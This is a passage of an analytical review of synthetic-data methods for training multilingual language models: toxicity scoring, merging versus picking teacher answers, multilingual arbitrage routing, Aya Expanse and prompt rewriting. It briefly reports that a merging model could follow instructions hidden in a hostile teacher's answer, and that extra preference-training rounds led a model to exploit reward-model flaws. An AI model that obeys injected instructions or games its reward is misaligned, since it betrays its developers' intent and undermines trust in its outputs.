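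Older work shows why human ratings would matter. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text from models that had undergone strong toxicity reduction. Most of the samples that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the automatic score further would make the text less toxic to human readers. A score of 42.7 may therefore overstate the remaining toxicity in some texts and miss it in others.

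The score also has no natural unit, so a score that is 40 per cent lower doesn't mean 40 per cent less toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues note that the score doesn't correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would object to it.

Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs the tool, has also retrained it without always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version of the tool in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, a paper from Fadaee's lab. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (a drop of 46 per cent, although the paper puts it at 49). One recent detoxification method's EMT fell from 33.2 to 23.6 without any change to the text. That drop is a third of the size of the effect that selection had on Mixtral.

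Shimabucoro and colleagues used the rescored prompts, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. Retraining the scoring tool therefore mainly makes it harder to compare their scores with those in other papers. It would affect their own comparison of selected and random answers only if the tool changed between those measurements.

Nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts, but the archive can't be used to score new answers. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or openly available classifiers with calibrated scores. Active inheritance can use any other scorer in place of $f$. Using one tool for selection and another for grading would reduce the circularity, provided the two don't make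 the same errors.

### Merging the candidates instead of picking one

Picking one answer discards everything in the others, including any parts that are better than anything in the winner. In *LLM-Blender* (2023), Jiang, Ren and Lin ranked the candidates and trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write a new answer from the best few. Fadaee, third of four authors, worked on a simpler version with Khairi, D'souza and colleagues in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (2025), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

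Their method, Fusion-of-N, gives the prompt and all the candidate answers to a large language model, which compares the answers' strengths and weaknesses and writes one answer that combines the best parts. The model needs no special training for this.

To compare merging answers with picking one, the team machine-translated 10,000 English prompts into nine languages. Five recent models answered each prompt. In one dataset, a reward model picked the best of the five answers. In the other, Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A, which was also one of the five models, merged them. The team then fine-tuned the same 111-billion-parameter student model on each dataset.

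GPT-4o judged the students' answers against those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 languages. The untrained student had a win rate of 22.8 per cent. Training on picked answers raised this to 43.8 per cent, and training on merged answers raised it to 46.3. On translation, the automatic quality score rose from 82.0 to 83.0 with picking and to 83.8 with merging. Merging did better on both tests, but most of the gain in win rate came with either method. The experiment had no student trained on randomly picked answers, so it doesn't show how much picking itself contributed.

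Merging answers worked better than picking the best one only when the answers came from different teachers. The team compared the training answers themselves with Gemini 2.5 Flash's on 1,000 prompts. Command A's answers had a win rate of 57.9 per cent, compared with 61.0 for the best picks from five teachers and 65.4 for the merged answers. When all five candidates came from DeepSeek-V3, merging and picking were practically equal, at 59.0 and 58.9.

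Merging also needs a capable model. When the merging model had only 4 billion parameters, picking worked better. Merging didn't beat picking for every student or task, either. A student with 7 billion parameters had a win rate of 17.1 per cent against the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro after training on merged answers and 17.8 per cent after training on picked ones, though its translations improved slightly more with merging. On school mathematics, the large student scored 89.2 per cent with merging and 90.5 per cent with picking. This makes sense for problems with one correct answer, because combining a right solution with wrong ones can spoil it.

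*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues for picking one candidate answer instead of merging several, partly because earlier findings showed that merged answers often just copy one candidate. It also reports that a model trained to compare candidates and choose between them can do as well as merging. In an older paper, Khairi and colleagues saw less copying. When they matched merged answers to the candidates in three languages, no teacher accounted for more than about half of the text. Picking also lets developers check every candidate in advance, whereas each merged answer is new and needs its own check.

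Merging candidate answers has not yet been tested as an alternative to picking one for steering a property such as toxicity. Khairi and colleagues measured general quality, translation and reasoning, but not toxicity or vocabulary. They suggest combining the two approaches by filtering out unsafe candidates before merging the rest. They also warn that merging probably protects less well against a hostile teacher than picking does, because the merging model could follow instructions hidden in a candidate answer.

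## Does drawing on several teacher models help in languages other than English?

Multilingual arbitrage selects for general quality instead of a single property such as toxicity. This worked in the main experiment. On 49.3 per cent of prompts, GPT-4 preferred a student trained on the best-scoring answers from several teachers to one trained on the best single teacher's answers. It preferred the single-teacher student on 38.5 per cent. By the paper's own measure, that gain is half the one reported in the preprint's abstract.

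### Three ways to route a prompt

In fixed routing, developers decide in advance which teacher handles each language. For example, every Ukrainian prompt might go to a model specialised in Slavic languages. This needs only one answer per prompt, but the developers must know which teachers are good at which languages.

In reward-based routing, every teacher available for the language answers the prompt, a reward model scores the answers, and the student trains on the highest-scoring one. This doesn't require knowing in advance which teacher is best, but all the other answers go unused.

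Learned routing tries to avoid that cost. A small model, the router, reads only the prompt and predicts which teacher would earn the highest reward, and only that teacher answers. To train the router, Odumakinde and colleagues had the teachers answer about 60,000 practice prompts and scored every answer with the reward model. They then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(p_i,\mathbf{r}_i)=\mathrm{KL}\big(R(p_i),\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{r}_i)\big)$$

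where $p_i$ is a prompt, $\mathbf{r}_i$ the list of its teachers' rewards and $R(p_i)$ the probabilities that the router gives to the teachers. The softmax function turns the rewards into shares that add up to 1, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the router's probabilities are from those shares.

Suppose three teachers earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each reward, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by the total to get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the router predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.08, and training moves its prediction towards the shares. Rewards of −8, −9 and −10 would produce the same shares, because softmax depends only on the differences between rewards. The router therefore learns which teacher is best for a prompt, but not whether any of them is good enough.

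### Nine teachers and seven languages

The pool had nine teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three were general models: Cohere's Aya 23 8B, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The team trained four more on groups of related or neighbouring languages, and added one model chosen for Chinese and one for Turkish. The student was another copy of Aya 23 8B.

The team used NLLB, a Meta translation model, to translate 10,000 English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian, making 70,000 prompts in all. GPT-4 then compared the answers the student models gave to 200 other prompts in each language.

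The reward model's choices show why fixed routing is risky. The reward model picked Llama 3's answer for 60 per cent of English prompts and Aya 23's for 53 per cent of Arabic ones. The Turkish model led a public leaderboard for Turkish, but its answers were picked for only 0.6 per cent of Turkish prompts. Both the reward model and Aya 23 came from Cohere, and the paper doesn't check whether that affected the choices.

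| Student's training answers | Against random routing (wins–losses, %) | Against Gemma 2 as only teacher (wins–losses, %) | Tokens per answer | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based routing | 56.2–25.6 | 49.3–38.5 | 164 | 59.53 |
| Fixed routing | 52.7–29.8 | 47.9–42.2 | 161 | 59.87 |
| Learned routing | 46.4–33.0 | 45.0–43.6 | 243 | 59.25 |
| Random routing | – | – | 144 | 59.05 |
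| Gemma 2 only | – | – | 141 | 59.30 |
| Llama 3's English answers, translated | 39.5–54.4 | – | 197 | 58.27 |
| None (untrained student) | – | – | 77 | 58.41 |

The benefit came from selecting among the teachers' answers. Mixing teachers didn't help by itself. A student trained only on Llama 3's answers did slightly better than one trained with random routing, by 47.2 per cent to 42.8. Adding more answers didn't help either. In the 2025 version by Odumakinde and colleagues, a student trained on every teacher's answer to every prompt had several times as much data, but it lost to the student with reward-based routing in all seven languages, by an average of 33 per cent to 50.

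The four language-group models had learned partly from answers by Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion parameters, which complicates the comparison with single teachers. Routed students could benefit indirectly from that larger model through these specialists, which students with one general teacher did not have. This matters most for fixed routing, which was designed around the specialists.

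### How 28 per cent became 56

The paper reports most results as relative gains:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{losses}}$$

Reward-based routing won 56.2 per cent of comparisons against random routing and lost 25.6 per cent. The reported gain of 119.5 per cent is the difference, 30.6 points, divided by the loss rate. The formula leaves out ties, and its result grows very quickly when losses are rare.

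According to the preprint's abstract, gains over the best single teacher reach 56.5 per cent, but in the body of the paper that figure is the average gain over all three single teachers, a lead of 19.5 points. Reward-based routing led the best single teacher, Gemma 2, by 10.8 points, or 28.1 per cent (10.8 divided by 38.5).

If the 1,400 comparisons are independent, the margin of error on such a lead is about 5 points. The 10.8-point lead is well outside that margin, but learned routing's 1.4-point lead over Gemma 2 is within it. Learned routing, the flexible method that needs the least computation, may therefore be no better than choosing the right single teacher. However, developers don't know in advance which teacher that is, and learned routing beat the other two teachers more clearly.

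The differences were much smaller on multiple-choice tests of reasoning and common sense than in GPT-4's evaluations, which favored the routed students. Reward-based routing raised the untrained student's average on these tests by 1.1 points, only 0.2 points more than training on Gemma 2's answers alone.

### The 23-language version

For the 2025 version, Odumakinde and colleagues repeated reward-based routing with larger teachers (Command R+, Gemma 2 27B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2) and about 1.36 million prompts in 23 languages. In the abstract, they claim win rates of up to 80 per cent over models "like Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and Mistral v0.3". The student achieved the 80 per cent rate against Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Against Gemma 2 9B, it won 50.1 per cent of comparisons and lost 43.2 per cent.

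The student came out ahead of Gemma 2 9B in 19 of the 23 languages. But with only 200 prompts per language, a lead of less than about 13 points may be noise. The student led by more than that in Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Korean, Persian and Romanian, as did Gemma in English and French.

The average relative gain over five existing models was 153.5 per cent, but this includes a gain of 448 per cent over Mistral. Averaging the wins and losses before calculating the gain, the method that produced the 56.5 per cent figure in the smaller experiment, would give about 105 per cent.

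At this scale the paper compares the student only with existing models, not with a student trained on a single large teacher or one trained with random routing. The student's teachers were much larger than most of the models it was compared with, so these results can't separate the effect of routing from that of better teachers. The evidence for arbitrage itself comes from the seven-language experiment.

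### Low-resource languages and the ninefold saving

Odumakinde and colleagues report the largest gains for the least-resourced languages in their pool, Turkish and Ukrainian. The 2025 abstract instead says "low-resource languages", although both versions of the paper classify Turkish and Ukrainian as mid-resource. The paper's table doesn't support the claim when routing is compared with single teachers. Reward-based routing gained most in Chinese (114.5 per cent) and Arabic (75.7), followed by Ukrainian (59.9), English (55.2), Turkish (52.2), German (31.7) and French (22.5).

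The text gives average leads of 19.2 points for the two mid-resource languages and 13.2 for the other five. These figures conflict with the overall lead of 19.5 points, because the average over all seven languages can't be higher than both group averages.

Turkish and Ukrainian gained the most over random routing, at 228.9 and 172.9 per cent, possibly because random routing often picks teachers that are weak in those languages. A developer could avoid that problem by choosing one good teacher instead of routing.

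Learned routing needed roughly a quarter as many answers as reward-based routing. The paper also describes it as nine times more efficient, because it needs one answer per prompt instead of nine, but an appendix lists only three teachers for Arabic, five each for Chinese and Turkish, and four for each of the other languages. Reward-based routing therefore needed about 290,000 answers for the 70,000 prompts.

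Even that leaves out the answers used to train the router. If the training prompts were spread evenly over the languages, the teachers wrote about 250,000 answers to them. Learned routing then needed about 320,000 answers in total, more than the method it was meant to make more efficient. It would need fewer answers than that method beyond roughly 80,000 prompts, so it makes sense for large datasets or a router that developers reuse.

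### Did the judge reward length?

Model judges can favour long answers, and the routed students wrote longer answers than the others, averaging 164 tokens with reward-based routing compared with 144 with random routing. The paper doesn't report win rates adjusted for length.

Length can't explain the whole ranking, though. The student trained on translated English answers wrote 197 tokens on average and still lost clearly to random routing. It also lost, by 37.4 per cent to 55.7 per cent, to a student trained on answers that Llama 3 had written directly in each language. Learned routing produced the longest answers, at 243 tokens, but the smallest gains of the three routing methods. A preference for longer answers may still have added to the lead of reward-based routing, since translation errors could have cancelled out that advantage for the student trained on translations. The token counts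 cover only four of the seven languages.

The first version lists two limitations: it has no safety evaluation, and all its teachers had about 8 billion parameters. The 2025 version adds larger teachers but still reports no safety results. This is a serious gap because Shimabucoro and colleagues found that toxicity rose in their student models.

### Arbitrage in Aya Expanse

Cohere used arbitrage in a released product within months. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two models for 23 languages, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The team trained a pool of teachers for different language groups and used reward-based routing to choose among their answers.

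They also used the rejected answers. With a method called direct preference optimisation, they trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. They then ran three more rounds, in which the model generated new answers for the reward model to rank. Further rounds added little and sometimes led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

The report gives the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B on a set of difficult prompts. The older Aya 23 had a win rate of 39.1 per cent. The new model's was 48.2 per cent after fine-tuning on arbitrage data, about 53 per cent after the team averaged the weights of several trained versions, and 60.4 per cent after preference training.

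Dang and colleagues present the first increase, of 9.1 points, as evidence that arbitrage works. But Aya Expanse also started from a newer base model than Aya 23. To isolate the effect of arbitrage, the team would have needed to fine-tune the same base model on answers from one teacher or from randomly chosen teachers, and the report includes no such test.

The report also shows that win rates depend on the judge. Aya Expanse's win rate against Gemma 2 9B was 9.3 points higher with GPT-4o-mini as the judge than with GPT-4o, a difference as large as the improvement credited to arbitrage. The team published the lower figures. Aya Expanse 8B won more comparisons than Gemma 2 9B but scored lower on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge, with 53.7 per cent against 62.6.

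### Better prompts for a single teacher

Arbitrage improves the answers but leaves the machine-translated prompts as they are. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora and colleagues instead kept one teacher, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and had it rewrite translated prompts before answering them.

The experiments covered three kinds of prompt rewriting in 12 European languages. The first removed clumsy phrasing, for example by replacing "Thanksgiving" in a German prompt with the German word for a harvest festival. The other two each started from the prompts this produced. Cultural adaptation changed the content to suit local readers, so the prompt might ask about Christmas in Germany instead. Difficulty enhancement added constraints and extra steps. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, and the rewritten data made up about 48 per cent of its training examples.

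| Prompts | Global-MMLU (%) | School mathematics (%) | Win rate against "translated" student (%) | Characters per training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5 | 56.2 | – | 2,451 |
| More natural | 53.1 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 2,490 |
| Culturally adapted | 57.9 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 2,352 |
| More difficult | 54.5 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 5,322 |
| Half adapted, half difficult | 57.2 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 3,873 |

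Making the prompts' phrasing smoother did little for knowledge or mathematics, but changing their content had a much larger effect. The result for cultural adaptation is the most convincing because its training answers were slightly shorter than those for the translated prompts, so extra training text doesn't explain it. The more difficult prompts produced answers more than twice as long, which means the student trained on them also saw far more text in each language.

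The gains were less consistent in the languages with the least data. In Basque and Welsh, making prompts more natural lowered mathematics scores, though the other rewrites raised them. The open-ended test prompts were translations, and a language model judged the answers. Mora and colleagues say human ratings would be needed to confirm the rankings. They suggest combining their method with several teachers but didn't test this.

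### What makes a good multilingual teacher

Routing is worthwhile only if different teachers are best in different languages. Miranda and colleagues tested this in *Polyglot Teachers* by training a separate student on data from each of ten teachers in each of six languages. They rated teachers with a score that combines data quality and the student's test results, where 0 is average.

Gemma 3 27B had the highest average, 0.726, just ahead of Aya Expanse 32B at 0.706. Llama 3.1 70B came ninth with 0.140. Neither a teacher's size nor its own benchmark scores significantly predicted how well it taught, although the test of size covered only nine models.

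Four teachers shared the top scores across the six languages, which supports the premise of arbitrage. Choosing the top teacher for each language in hindsight would raise the average from 0.726 to 0.911. About 85 per cent of the gain comes from Indonesian, where Aya Expanse scored 1.153 and Gemma 3 27B only 0.214. For most of the other languages, the best overall teacher was nearly as good as the top teacher for that language. Miranda and colleagues didn't train any student on a mixture of teachers, so these figures are only a rough indication of what fixed routing could add.

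Their detailed results also raise a problem for reward-based routing, which relies on the highest-scoring answers making the best training data. In Arabic, a judge model rated the answers of Cohere's Command A highest on average, yet the students trained on them did worst on the tests. The best Arabic students learned from IBM's Granite 4.0, whose answers had the second-lowest rating. These tests covered mathematics, cultural knowledge and recognising better answers, not open-ended writing, and the judge wasn't the reward model used for arbitrage. Across all languages, data quality and student results had a moderate rank correlation of 0.41.

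The best teacher can also depend on the student. For three of the four base models that Miranda and colleagues tried, a teacher from the student's own model family ranked first or second. The routers in *Multilingual Arbitrage* do not account for the student.

The quality of the prompt translation also mattered. Gemma 3 27B scored an average of 1.36 over three languages when it translated the prompts itself before answering them, but only 0.80 when a small version of NLLB translated them. Miranda and colleagues conclude that unnatural prompts are the bottleneck. Mora and colleagues found only a small benefit from smoother phrasing, but they had started with a stronger translation system, which left less to repair. Odumakinde and colleagues also used NLLB, though a larger version than Miranda's group, so weak prompts may have limited all their students, whichever teacher answered.

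None of these methods does much for languages that no available model writes well. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), including Fadaee, warn that synthetic data favours languages that already have capable models. They add that model judges are probably less reliable in other languages, which would make both routing and evaluation harder. In their 2025 version, Odumakinde and colleagues call arbitrage for extremely low-resource languages "currently infeasible" because there are too few suitable teachers.
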